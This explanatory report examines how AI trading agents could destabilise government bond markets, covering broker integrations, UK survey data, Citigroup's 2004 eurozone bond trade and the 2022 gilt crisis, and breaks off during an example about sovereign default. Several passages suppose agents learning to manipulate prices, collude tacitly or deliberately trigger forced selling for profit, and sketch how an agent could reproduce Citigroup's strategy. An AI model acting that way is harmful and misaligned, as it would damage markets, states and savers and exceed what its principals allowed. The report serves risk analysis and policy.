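# AI trading agents and the risk of destabilising government bond markets

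## Government bond markets and AI agents that can trade

A government bond is a tradable loan to a state. The state pays the bondholder a fixed sum of interest each year and repays the loan on a set date. British government bonds are called gilts, and American ones are called Treasuries. Governments sell bonds to cover deficits and repay older debt. Banks, pension funds and other investors hold them because they are usually the safest asset in their currency and because lenders readily accept them as security.

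Computers have traded government bonds for more than two decades. AI agents are newer. They are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools with limited human direction. During 2026 several retail brokers let customers connect such agents to live accounts, and central bankers began to ask whether agents told to make a profit could damage a market that a state depends on. The agents might manipulate prices, collude, or all sell at once. There is no public case of an AI agent attacking a government bond market. The evidence comes from episodes in which people or simpler programs did the damage, simulations, and tests on language models.

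### Price, yield and duration

Take a bond that pays £4 a year for ten years and then repays £100. Someone who buys it for £100 earns 4% a year, and this annual return at the current price is the bond's yield. Now suppose investors come to want 5%. The contract fixes the payments, so only the price can adjust. For a yield y the price is

P = 4/(1+y) + 4/(1+y)² + … + 104/(1+y)¹⁰

and at 5% that comes to £92.28. Price and yield are therefore two ways of stating one fact, and they move in opposite directions. When a news report has gilt yields jumping, gilt prices have fallen.

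How far the price falls depends on how long the holder has to wait for the money. Duration measures this. It is the average wait for the bond's payments, with each payment weighted by its present value, and for the bond above it is 8.4 years. Dividing by 1+y gives the "modified" duration, 8.1, which converts a change in yield directly into a change in price:

percentage change in price ≈ −(modified duration) × (change in yield, in percentage points)

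Under the rule, a one-percentage-point rise in yield lowers the price by 8.1%. The true fall is 7.7%, because the rule uses a straight line to approximate the curved relation between price and yield. The difference hardly matters for small moves. A thirty-year bond with the same 4% interest has a modified duration of 17.3, so its price moves about twice as much as the ten-year bond's for the same change in yield. Traders usually measure yield changes in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. A rise of one basis point costs the holder of £100 million of the ten-year bond about £81,000, and the holder of £100 million of the thirty-year bond about £173,000.

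### Who trades, and with whose money

Dealers, most of them banks, quote prices at which they will buy and sell bonds, and they hold a stock of bonds between trades. This provides much of the market's liquidity, the ease of trading a given amount without moving the price much. But dealers' willingness to trade has limits, and a dealer that has already bought more bonds than it wanted will quote a lower price for the next one or offer to buy a smaller amount.

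Pension funds and insurers buy long bonds because they have promised payments decades ahead. Hedge funds trade on small price differences, mostly with borrowed money. Central banks bought government bonds on a vast scale after 2008 and again in the pandemic, and several are now letting those holdings shrink. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warned in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a post on the International Monetary Fund's blog, that this retreat, together with greater reliance on price-sensitive investors, could make yields more volatile. Hedge funds may have to sell when prices fall, while central banks that hold bonds for policy reasons do not sell in response.

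The reason lies in the repo market. A repo is a short-term loan secured by a bond, and it is the main way to borrow to hold bonds. Suppose a fund buys £100 million of the ten-year bond with £2 million of its own money and £98 million borrowed through repo. Using borrowing or derivatives to hold a position larger than one's own capital is called leverage, and here the position is fifty times the fund's capital. If the yield rises by 25 basis points, the price falls by 2%, which wipes out the fund's £2 million. Well before then, the lender will have demanded more cash or bonds, which is known as a margin call. A fund that cannot meet the call must sell at whatever price it can get. Forced sales lower the price further and bring other funds closer to their own margin calls. Something similar happened to British pension funds in 2022.

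The futures market is also linked to the bond market. A bond future is an exchange-traded contract to buy or sell bonds on a later date at a price agreed today, and both sides post margin that the clearing house adjusts at least daily. Futures and the bonds themselves (the "cash" market) rarely trade at exactly consistent prices. Hedge funds buy whichever is relatively cheap and sell the other, commonly buying the bond with repo money and selling the future. The price gap is tiny, so the trade is worthwhile only with heavy leverage. In ordinary times this trading keeps the two prices close together, but a margin call on the future, or a repo lender's refusal to renew, can lead funds to sell their bonds. An agent that can trade only futures could therefore affect a government's borrowing costs.

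The cost to the state of a fall in bond prices depends on how long the fall lasts. Interest on existing fixed-rate bonds does not change, but new bonds have to offer the current yield. One extra percentage point on £100 billion of new debt costs £1 billion a year for the life of the bonds. A spike in yields that ends within days costs the treasury little, unless an auction takes place during it.

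Higher yields affect banks sooner, because the bonds they hold lose value and so do the bonds their borrowers have pledged as collateral. Vamvakidis and Wu list this loss of collateral value, along with lower valuations for other assets, among the ways the effects of higher yields spread. In the Fund's adverse scenario, a broad stress test that covers more than bonds, banks with 22% of global banking assets fall below their regulatory capital limits, up from 18% a year earlier. The same shock reaches households through mortgages. Lenders base fixed mortgage rates on market interest rates that follow government yields, and when those yields move too fast for lenders to price loans reliably, lenders may raise their rates or withdraw offers.

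### Algorithms, learners and language-model agents

"AI trading" covers programs that have little in common. Most automated trading is done by trading algorithms, which are programs that place orders by fixed or statistically fitted rules. One might split a large sale into small pieces over an afternoon, while another might quote bond prices all day and adjust them as its stock of bonds grows. A developer can usually identify the rule behind an order. These programs can do great harm when a rule is bad or the inputs are wrong, but they will not produce a new kind of trade.

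Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. For a trading program, the reward is normally profit, perhaps less a penalty for risk. The program tries orders in a simulated or real market, observes what they earn, and shifts towards those that earned more. Its developers choose the reward and the permitted actions, and training produces the strategy. If misleading other traders is profitable and the reward doesn't penalise it, training will favour it, although nobody asked for it and the program has no concept of deceit.

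A language-model agent starts from an instruction in ordinary words, such as to make as much as possible from gilt futures this week without losing more than 5%. It can read news and central bank speeches, write and run code, and revise its plan when a trade goes wrong. It also has general knowledge from its training text, including accounts of how traders have squeezed or manipulated markets. It takes seconds to respond, while a fast trading algorithm takes millionths of a second, but it can write and run a fast algorithm itself.

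Firms can combine all of these. A-Team Insight, a trade site on financial technology, describes a design in which predictable rule-based engines handle execution and market making. Reinforcement learning adjusts the engines' settings and timing within set limits, and a language-model "copilot" gives traders warnings and recommendations. The language model has the widest knowledge of the three components but the least power to trade. Retail brokers have gone further.

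### What an agent needs in order to trade

To trade, an agent needs a data feed for prices, news and its own positions, a means of analysis (the model and any code it can run), a connection to a broker, and permission to place orders through it. Until recently, the connection was the difficult part. Most of the new broker links use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard released in late 2024 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that, at launch, an agent at the American broker Robinhood could use the protocol to read account value, buying power, balances and order history, and to trade shares but no other assets.

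A person can step in at each of these points. The account holder chooses which data and tools to connect and how much money the agent can use. Robinhood has the customer fund a separate account for the agent. According to its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, customers can review each trade before it goes out, and approvals are on by default. But The Information reported that agents there can carry out a strategy without a human approving each transaction. Interactive Brokers, another American firm, is more cautious. It connected Claude to its 4.75 million customer accounts on 1 June, Finance Magnates reported, and sends every order an agent drafts to a tab where the client must approve it. After approval, the broker and the exchange can still reject an order, and someone can cancel it before it trades or disconnect the agent.

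Human approval of each trade works for a customer who trades twice a week, but much less well for a trading desk. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Seers's Reuters report, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. A person who has to approve several hundred orders a day will sooner or later stop reading them, and an agent that must wait for approval loses much of its commercial value.

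### How far firms have gone

Britain has the most detailed figures on what financial firms now allow AI agents to do. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on 26 October, is the fourth survey of the subject that the two have run together. It received answers from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which had detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 80% of the 105 had deployed AI agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. The share of firms using agents varies widely with what the agents are allowed to do.

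| What the agent may do | Share of firms in the full survey |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act under conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares overlap, since one firm can run several kinds of agent. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms.

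Firms were even more cautious about trading. According to DIGIT, at most 9% foresaw letting agents carry out trades, start payments or settle outcomes for customers, including plans for the coming year. The most common agents were for coding and office productivity. Seers reported similar comments from Breeden, who said that firms in trading give autonomous AI mainly lower-risk operational jobs, and warned that this might soon change. Higher figures tend to include experiments. The same Reuters story cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of finance firms were using agentic AI, but the law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the findings, put the share beyond the pilot stage at around 21%.

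The British figures are self-reported, and the sample is small enough that two or three answers can noticeably shift a percentage. They also don't cover everyone who can trade gilts. A hedge fund abroad may never have received the questionnaire, and a survey of firms would not include a retail customer's agent. Still, what is known about the largest traders is consistent with the figures. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), citing the Financial Times in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

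Traders do not expect to hand over to AI agents soon. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), published by the trade publication Risk.net on 20 November, gives two reasons for their view, the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Relationships matter more in trading bonds than in trading shares. A pension fund with a very large block of long gilts to sell will often approach a dealer it knows rather than show the order to the whole market, and the dealer's price depends partly on trust that the fund is not hiding a second block. Senior traders at a bond industry summit in Boston also said that duties to clients must limit how far desks automate, according to *FILS US 2026* (Barnes, 2026).

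People whose jobs are in question have a stake in the forecast, and some of their managers see it differently. Another Risk.net article, *AI could shrink trader roles*, reports that markets heads at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm named bond markets among the areas "ripe for robots", and that one senior figure wondered about replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Alex Svanevik, who runs the analytics company Nansen, made a bolder forecast about cryptocurrency. He told Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028, though he too has a commercial interest. The Bank of England's position is between these views. Its response to a report by Parliament's Treasury Committee described the risks from advanced AI as likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and its Financial Policy Committee,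 which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

Autonomous agents currently seem to play a negligible role in government bond markets, mostly because firms' policies keep them out. The technical components are already sold to retail customers, so this could change faster than the survey, which runs every two years, would show.

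### Three routes to harm

An agent could damage a bond market by deliberately exploiting forced selling. The agent, or the person instructing it, would work out how far the price must drop before leveraged holders have to sell, take a position that gains from a fall, and then sell enough to start one. Bank of England officials have raised the possibility that an AI system might learn to cause market stress because stress is profitable. A small account would struggle to do this in Treasuries, because roughly a trillion dollars of them change hands on an average day and its orders would barely move the price. The plan requires large capital or leverage, a thinly traded part of the market, or other investors so stretched that a small amount of selling is enough to trigger forced sales.

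Trading programs can learn to manipulate prices or collude without anyone planning it. In training, a program may find that some patterns of orders raise its reward by creating a false price. Several programs may each find that competing less fiercely is more profitable, and settle into doing so without communicating. 凤凰网 cites a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs drifted into manipulating prices by responding to one another. In a bond market, collusion could do its damage slowly. Dealers' programs would keep the gap between buying and selling prices wide, so every investor would pay a little more to trade, and in time the state would pay more too.

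The remaining route is similar behaviour, in which many agents take the same side at once because they share a model, a data source or a way of reading the news. None of them needs to be large or to break a rule. Finance Magnates reports that Claude powers nine of ten broker AI agents now trading live accounts. DIGIT noted that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British firms in the survey rated highly material. So far, though, agents control little money. Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information. If each account held $10,000, a generous guess, they would together hold $700 million, less than a thousandth of a day's trading in Treasuries.

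*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. These dangers can be hard to tell apart as they happen. A sudden fall in gilt prices on heavy selling looks much the same on a screen whether one trader engineered it or a thousand agents reacted alike to a headline. Telling the two apart requires records of who sent each order and, if an agent sent it, the agent's instructions and logs.

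## Citigroup's sale of eurozone government bonds in 2004

On Monday 2 August 2004, traders at Citigroup in London sold about €12.9 billion of eurozone government bonds, most of it in 18 seconds, and bought €3.8 billion back within the hour, making $18.2 million. People devised the strategy, and their software only sent the orders they had specified. The case is still useful for thinking about AI agents because the traders profited from moving prices in several linked government bond markets, and because their plan, orders and prices are on the public record. Most of the detail comes from the *Final Notice* (2005), the penalty decision of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator.

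### Two markets for the same debt

Eurozone government bonds and their futures traded on two closely linked markets. Banks traded the bonds with one another on MTS, a platform that handled about 70% of electronic trading in European government bonds, according to The Independent. The futures traded on Eurex, a German exchange, where the main contracts were the Bund (on ten-year German bonds) and the Bobl (on five-year ones). Banks calculated their bond prices from the Eurex price feed, so a rise in the Bund future raised the quotes for Italian, Dutch and Belgian bonds almost at once.

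Nobody on Eurex had to offer a price. On MTS, market makers had to post firm bids and offers in specified bonds for a minimum time each day, and had to trade at those prices if another member accepted them. Governments liked this arrangement because investors pay more for bonds that they can easily sell. *Size and Heterogeneity Matter* (Martínez-Resano, 2005), a paper from Spain's central bank, cites a finding that the gaps between bids and offers were five times tighter than the MTS rules required, because governments informally asked dealers for the tightest quotes possible.

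As a result, MTS displayed more bids than its dealers wanted to fill at one time. A dealer with bids on fifty bonds expects to buy one or two of them and then adjust the rest, so the fifty bids together overstate how much the dealer is willing to buy. One senior trader called this a "liquidity mirage" in GlobalCapital's *Citigroup under scrutiny as memo hints at trade intent*. But the bids were binding, and anyone who could accept all of them before the dealers reacted could sell the full amount.

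### How the plan was supposed to pay

In July 2004 Citigroup encouraged its European government bond desk to raise profits by taking more risk with the bank's own money and finding new strategies. A trader in thirty-year bonds noticed that the bids on MTS had grown and that he could add them up. In an e-mail on 20 July he proposed comparing the quantity of ten-year bonds that dealers would buy within, say, 2 cents of the market price with the quantity of futures needed to push the Bund price up by 10 cents. When the first quantity was larger, he wrote, the desk should buy futures to push their price up and then sell bonds to every bidder on MTS.

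His colleagues' version had three steps. Over several days they would buy bonds and sell futures against them, so that a general rise or fall in prices would cost them little. Then, on a morning when they expected futures to rise anyway and no economic data was due, they would buy the futures back. This would leave them with only the bonds, which they would then sell all at once.

The trade's profit follows from the figures in the e-mail. Suppose the futures price climbs steadily by 10 cents per €100 of bonds while the traders buy, so that they pay on average 5 cents more than the starting price. Cash bonds follow the future up by 10 cents, and the traders sell theirs at most 2 cents below the market, for at least 8 cents more than the starting price. The gain is at least 3 cents per €100, or €2.4 million on €8 billion of bonds. In a single market the same trade would normally lose money,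 because selling would push the price down about as far as buying had pushed it up. Here the purchases moved the futures price a long way, while the dealers' firm bids held the cash price steady during the sale.

Citigroup therefore had to finish the sale before the dealers could withdraw. Traders normally typed in MTS orders one after another, but Citigroup's desk reconfigured its trading software to show the total of all firm bids and to accept every bid within a chosen price range almost simultaneously. The traders called this tool "the spreadsheet" and the strategy "Dr Evil", after a film villain. Donald's *Applying Germany's Market Manipulation Rules to Disruptive Trades*, relying on the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, says the futures purchases were called "Mini Me".

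The e-mail listed benefits beyond the profit, and these caused the most anger when the e-mail leaked in early 2005. Its author thought such trades would make it costly for competitors to quote on MTS, widen the gaps between bids and offers, and drive out some smaller dealers. It is unclear how far the traders shared these aims. The e-mail's author did not take part in the trade, some of the traders who did had not seen his e-mail, and not all of them agreed with it.

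The head of European interest rate trading approved the plan on 28 or 29 July, on the understanding that the desk would buy the equivalent of 25,000 to 40,000 Bund contracts. Nobody consulted the bank's lawyers, compliance staff or independent risk managers. The traders first tried the plan on 30 July, but futures prices rose too quickly and they sold the contracts they had bought.

### The morning of 2 August

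Between 09:12 and 10:29 the desk bought 66,214 futures, equivalent to about 55,000 Bund contracts and well above the approved range. These purchases made up roughly 18% of all Bund and Bobl trading in the period. The Bund rose from €114.25 to €114.61, and the Italian, Belgian and Dutch bonds for which the notice gives prices rose by 28 to 31 cents. By then a one-basis-point change in yield would have changed the value of the desk's position by almost €5 million, more than four times its overnight limit. The desk had no limit for positions held during the day.

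The traders activated the spreadsheet shortly before 10:29. In 18 seconds it sent 188 sell orders for 119 bonds on 11 MTS platforms, and 158 of the orders were executed. MTS dealers bought €11.3 billion of bonds, close to an average day's volume on MTS, and Citigroup sold another €1.5 billion on other domestic markets.

The traders sold much more than they had meant to. They held €8 billion to €9 billion of bonds. They could see €11 billion to €12 billion of bids within their price limits, and they assumed that 20% to 30% of their orders would fail because dealers would change their quotes. None failed in the way they had expected. They had tested the tool with only a handful of live trades, which could not show how MTS would handle so many orders at once. The traders then saw no confirmations for about 20 seconds and concluded that the tool had not worked. They sold still more by resending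 the orders for five-year bonds and selling about 10,000 futures. When the confirmations arrived, they found they had sold €3.8 billion of bonds they did not own.

The traders rebuilt the spreadsheet to buy instead of sell, and at about 11:25 bought back €3.8 billion of bonds on MTS at lower prices, which added to the profit. Citigroup maintained that this purchase had never been part of the plan, but rival dealers doubted it. The head of rates trading at one bank told GlobalCapital that competitors had phoned that morning to ask whether there had been a mistake, and would have helped. Citigroup then used "exactly the same mechanism to buy it back", he or she said. The failure-rate assumption supports Citigroup's account of the overselling, although the FSA also found that the traders had deliberately erred on the side of selling too much.

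The bid prices of seven bonds listed in the notice fell by between 0.15% and 0.37%. For a ten-year bond, a 0.16% fall in price corresponds to a rise in yield of about two basis points. Moves of that size were common, but they rarely happened without news, and a single trader rarely caused them. Most prices recovered about half of their fall within an hour, perhaps helped by Citigroup's own purchases.

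The effect on liquidity was far greater. At 10:25 dealers were offering to trade about €12.4 billion of the 119 bonds. Ten minutes later they were offering €195 million, and no dealer was quoting five of the seven listed bonds. The most heavily traded bonds took two hours or more to return to normal, and some dealers stayed away for up to three days. If a government had held an auction that afternoon, the absence of dealers would probably have been a bigger problem for it than the move of two basis points.

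### What the authorities decided

MTS acted first. From 4 August, it limited each dealer's trades in any two minutes to €1 billion or 20% of average daily volume over the previous ten days, whichever was greater, according to *Citi trades prompt MTS limits*, a report on Risk.net. The platform dropped the limit on 10 September, citing market consensus. It later addressed the overstated bids more directly by letting dealers link their quotes, so that a dealer who had just traded one of five linked bonds no longer had to honour its prices for the other four.

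The FSA fined Citigroup £13.96 million, made up of the £9.96 million profit and a £4 million penalty. It found that the bank had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence or to control its business properly. It did not find market abuse and took no action against any individual. The FSA concluded that Citigroup had been careless about a foreseeable disruption, but had not intended it or been reckless, and that the strategy's success "did not depend on price positioning or other distortive behaviour".

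That last finding is hard to reconcile with the e-mail, in which pushing up the futures is the first step. The FSA could be right if the traders were mostly profiting from a rise they had expected anyway. In support of that reading, four-fifths of the futures trading that morning was between other people. BaFin, the German regulator, interpreted the same purchases differently. One of its officials said there was concrete evidence that the traders had tried to push prices up artificially and then profit from it, according to DW's *German Regulators Probe Citigroup* (2005).

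BaFin had no power to punish manipulation and passed the case to prosecutors in Frankfurt, who cleared six traders. According to The Irish Times' *Citigroup cleared of wrong doing*, the prosecutors said they could not show an intent to deceive, which the law in force in August 2004 required. They added that such trades might be punishable under a new law that took effect that October. Donald applied the new law to the press accounts and thought the trades would probably count as manipulation. BaFin stood by its finding. The only penalty Eurex imposed was a €5,000 fine, because one of the traders was not registered with the exchange.

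The appeals board of MTS was harsher than the FSA in one respect. According to Mondo Visione's *MTS Wise Men Committee (Appeals Board, Collegio Di Probiviri)* (2005), it suspended Citigroup from MTS's Italian company for a month after ruling that the bank had broken the platform's rules on professional conduct, staff knowledge and acts that could harm the smooth operation of the market. But the board saw no major disruption on the day of the trade. Finextra's *Citi bond traders indicted over 'Dr Evil' trade* reported that Italian magistrates indicted seven former Citigroup traders for market manipulation about three years after the trade.

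Many in the market were unsure that Citigroup had done anything wrong, because dealers had posted binding prices and Citigroup had accepted them. Varma (2005), in *FSA order on Citigroup misguided*, objected that the FSA had made a large trade punishable without showing what was wrong with it. GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine* asked whether the trade would have been acceptable had senior managers considered it properly, and an FSA spokesman would say only that the bank had been careless. Martínez-Resano put much of the blame on compulsory quoting, which in his view produces liquidity that disappears under pressure, and noted that MTS had suffered earlier raids. Compulsory quoting is a good explanation of why the trade was possible, but it does little to excuse the futures purchases, since the dealers had to quote around the market price and Citigroup was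 helping to move that price.

### What an agent would have needed

An AI agent told to increase a bond desk's profits would have had much the same instruction as Citigroup's traders. To find and carry out their strategy, it would have needed live data on futures prices and the firm bids across MTS, permission to trade in both markets, and a way to send nearly two hundred orders before dealers could respond. The comparison in the e-mail is simple arithmetic, and a program could repeat it all day for any pair of linked markets.

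Learning the strategy by trial and error would have been harder. The profit comes only at the end, after days of building a position and more than an hour of buying at rising prices, and a first success drives away the dealers needed for a second. A reinforcement-learning program would have to practise in a simulated market and rely on the simulator's assumption about how many orders go through, a number Citigroup's traders themselves got wrong. A language-model agent could find the plan without this practice, either by working it out from the two markets' rules or by recalling it from the FSA's notice, which has been public since 2005.

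The size of the plan would stop most agents from copying it. It required billions of euros of bonds and a dealer's access to MTS, and according to the e-mail, only dealers with very good access could copy it. An agent on a large bank's trading desk might have both the bonds and the access, while a retail customer's agent has neither.

Such an agent would also have faced few clear prohibitions. MTS had no limit on volume that morning. GlobalCapital's *Under pressure, Citigroup climbs down on govie raid*, published a month after the trade, observed that Citigroup had broken a taboo nobody could have stated beforehand. The MTS rulebook did forbid acts that could harm the smooth operation of the market, but it set no numerical limit for such acts. Software that checks each order against a list of banned trades would have let all 188 orders through. An agent would have had to predict that the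 dealers would leave and treat that as a reason not to trade.

*Citigroup still affected by 'Dr Evil' bond strategy* reports that Citigroup arranged 10.1% of eurozone governments' debt sales in 2003 but only 2.3% in the nearly two years after its August 2004 trade. In those two years Deutsche Bank earned about $29 million from underwriting such bonds, roughly three times as much as Citigroup, according to the NZ Herald. The difference is about as large as Citigroup's profit from the trade, but it fell on a different department from the bond desk. An AI agent rewarded for the desk's results on 2 August would have recorded a gain of $18.2 million, with nothing deducted for the lower underwriting fees.

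## The gilt crisis of 2022 and the defences built since

Citigroup's traders moved ten-year yields by about two basis points, whereas the yield on thirty-year gilts rose by 130 basis points in three trading days in September 2022, without anyone planning it. A government announcement caused the first losses. British pension funds had borrowed heavily to hold long gilts, and the losses forced them to sell into a falling market, which caused further losses. AI agents played no part in the crisis, but anyone able to cause the first losses, or add to them at the right moment, could in principle set off the same spiral.

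### Why pension funds borrowed to buy gilts

A defined benefit pension scheme promises its members an income based on their salary and years of service. The cost of that promise today depends on interest rates. *Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a scheme that owes £100 in today's money forty years from now. With inflation at 2% and interest at 3%, the scheme must set aside £67.70 today. If the interest rate falls to 2%, it needs the full £100.

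Long gilts gain value when interest rates fall, so a scheme that owns enough of them is protected. Index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation, protect it best. Many schemes could not afford enough gilts, or wanted to keep some of their money in shares, which they expected to earn more. Liability-driven investment (LDI) solves this with borrowed money. The scheme puts part of its assets into an LDI fund, which uses repo or derivatives to hold more gilts than that money alone would buy. Large schemes have their own arrangements, while smaller ones share a "pooled" fund. In September 2022 LDI funds had about £300 billion of assets, nearly all in gilts and roughly half funded by borrowing.

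A rise in interest rates leaves most such schemes better off, because the cost of their pension promises falls by more than the value of their assets. But this gain is of little use in a crisis, because it comes from pensions due decades ahead, while the LDI fund has to find cash for its lenders within days.

### How a loss became a forced sale

An LDI fund might hold £100 million of a thirty-year gilt paying 4% a year, financed with £50 million from pension schemes and £50 million borrowed through repo, which gives it a leverage of 2. If the yield then rises from 4% to 5%, the price of the gilt falls by 15.4%.

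| £ million | Before | After the rise in yield | After selling gilts to restore leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilts | 100 | 84.6 | 69.3 |
| Repo borrowing | 50 | 50 | 34.6 |
| Capital | 50 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| Leverage | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The whole loss falls on the fund's capital, because the repo debt stays the same. Lenders ask for more collateral, and the fund's own risk limits tell it to bring leverage back down. It can ask the pension schemes for £7.7 million and use that to repay debt. If the money does not arrive in time, it has to sell £15.4 million of gilts. In general, a fund that wants to return to leverage L after a loss must sell

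(L − 1) × loss

At leverage of 2 it sells £1 of gilts for every £1 it has lost, and at leverage of 3 it sells £2.

Those sales lower prices again. Suppose each £1 of forced sales takes k pounds off the value of all the gilts that LDI funds hold. A first loss of D leads to sales of (L − 1)D, these lead to a second loss of k(L − 1)D, and so on. As long as k(L − 1) is below 1, the losses add up to

total loss = D / (1 − k(L − 1))

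With leverage of 2 and k at 0.5, the final loss is twice the first one. With leverage of 3 and the same k, each round of losses is as large as the one before, and the selling ends only when the funds run out of gilts or a new buyer appears. The formula treats k as fixed, but in a real market k rises as dealers accumulate unwanted bonds, so losses that shrink with each round at first can later stop shrinking.

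The fund in the table would survive a one-point rise comfortably. Many real funds had less room, since they held longer-duration bonds or used more leverage, and yields had already been rising all year. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Cunliffe (2022), then the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, illustrated the problem with a fall in gilt prices of about 30%. That fall would leave the fund in the table with £20 million of capital and leverage of 3.5.

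### Four trading days in September

On Thursday 22 September 2022, long gilt yields rose by about 20 basis points when the Bank of England raised interest rates and confirmed that it would start selling gilts it held. The next day the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts funded by borrowing. Yields rose another 30 basis points that day, and the first liability-driven investment (LDI) managers told the Bank they were worried.

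On Monday the thirty-year yield rose by about 50 basis points. By the evening LDI managers were warning that they would have to sell large quantities of long gilts if conditions worsened. Taken at face value, their warnings implied at least £50 billion of sales in a short time, in a market where about £12 billion of such gilts traded on an average day.

Yields fell by 20 basis points on Tuesday morning, and managers thought they could sell in a more orderly way at those levels. By the evening the thirty-year yield had risen 67 basis points from its morning level. Several managers then told the Bank that their funds would probably owe more than they owned. The funds would have to start winding up the next day, and the banks that had lent to them would probably sell the gilts they held as collateral.

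The Bank announced late on Wednesday morning that it would buy long gilts, and the thirty-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day. Before that week, its largest one-day rise in data going back to 2000 had been 29 basis points. Regulators had planned for a smaller shock. In 2018 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined whether large pension schemes could meet margin calls after a sudden rise in yields of up to 100 basis points, and Cunliffe wrote that other tests stopped at the same figure.

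The pension schemes had plenty of assets throughout. According to Pinter and colleagues, the debts of LDI funds at the height of the selling came to at most 15–20% of the combined balance sheet of the funds and the schemes behind them. But lenders had a claim only on what was inside the LDI fund. Moving money into the fund took time, often because a scheme's trustees had to give formal approval. In a pooled fund with twenty or more schemes, each also had a reason to wait to see whether the others would pay. Pooled funds sold about 13 percentage points more of their gilts than single-scheme funds did, after allowing for differences in their holdings. Life insurers, which kept similar debts on their own balance sheets, came under much less stress.

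Hedge funds could have bought gilts, since they had entered September betting that prices would fall and had made large profits. But Pinter and colleagues found signs in the trading data that the funds held back to buy at the lowest price. An AI agent told to make a profit would have the same reason to wait, and prices fall further as more buyers wait.

### How much of the fall came from forced selling

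The tax cuts would have lowered gilt prices even without forced selling, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Pinter and colleagues compared pairs of gilts with very similar maturities within the same hour. News about the government's finances should affect both gilts in a pair about equally. If LDI funds had owned much more of one gilt than the other before the crisis, any extra fall in that gilt's price is probably due to their selling.

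Their most cautious estimate is that selling by LDI funds lowered the price of the gilts the funds held by 6.9% at the worst point, and their headline estimate is about 10%. The discount had disappeared by the end of October, which suggests that the selling did not reflect bad news about those particular gilts. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024), a summary by the same economists for the Bank's staff blog, attributed half of the fall in gilt prices to LDI selling and said that fiscal policy probably explained the other half.

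That split is a rough estimate from the paired comparison. The method misses any fall that forced selling caused in both gilts of a pair, so the true share could be higher. In the formula above, a share of one half means the spiral doubled the original loss.

Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis* reports Gabor Pinter's finding that LDI funds sold £36 billion of gilts in three weeks, and that three firms accounted for 70% of the sector's sales. A trader trying to predict the selling would therefore have needed to know the positions of only a handful of managers.

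### Thirteen days of purchases

The Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts on each of 13 working days, £65 billion in all, and later doubled the daily limit for the last five days. It bought £19.3 billion. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), written by Bank staff, explains how the Bank tried to stop the spiral without giving investors a general guarantee.

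A central bank would normally lend before buying bonds, because a borrower keeps the risk of the bonds and a loan has an end date. But the LDI funds were trying to reduce their debts, so another loan was no use to them. The Bank of England decided it had to buy gilts, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses.

For each auction the Bank set a secret "reserve spread", the minimum amount by which the yield on an offer had to exceed the mid-market yield. A higher yield means a lower price, so sellers who merely wanted a good price stayed away, while funds that had to sell accepted the terms. On average, successful sellers of conventional gilts accepted yields up to about 5 basis points higher than the market's, which for a thirty-year gilt is a discount of slightly less than 1%. In the first six auctions the Bank bought only £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion that dealers offered.

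The method needs a market price as a reference, and index-linked gilts no longer had one. Dealers had been buying these gilts from LDI funds and selling conventional gilts to the Bank instead, until they could take no more index-linked ones. By Monday 10 October, almost no buyers were left. The next day, the Bank added index-linked gilts to its purchases and set Monday's closing yields as the lowest it would accept.

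The Bank had also announced from the start that purchases would end on 14 October. Andrew Bailey, its governor, repeated on 11 October that there would be no extension, and LDI funds then sold more. The deadline led the funds to cut their debts, as the Bank wanted, but it also concentrated sales in the final days. By 12 January 2023, the Bank had sold everything it had bought.

Inflation was about 10% when the Bank made these purchases, and it was raising interest rates and about to sell gilts. Buying them risked looking like a reversal of monetary policy, or like help for a government that had borrowed too much. The Bank could more easily argue that neither was true because it bought a small amount and resold it quickly, but a longer crisis would have made that argument harder.

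### When fear of default causes default

In the gilt crisis, the weak borrowers were the funds that held the state's bonds. A state can also face a run itself if lenders' fears make its debt unaffordable, as the economist Guillermo Calvo argued in 1988.

A state has to borrow £100 billion for one year, and safe loans pay 3%. There is a 90% chance of a good year, in which it can repay up to £120 billion, and a 10% chance of a bad year, in which it can repay only £105 billion. If it cannot pay in full, it defaults, and the lenders recover £60 billion.

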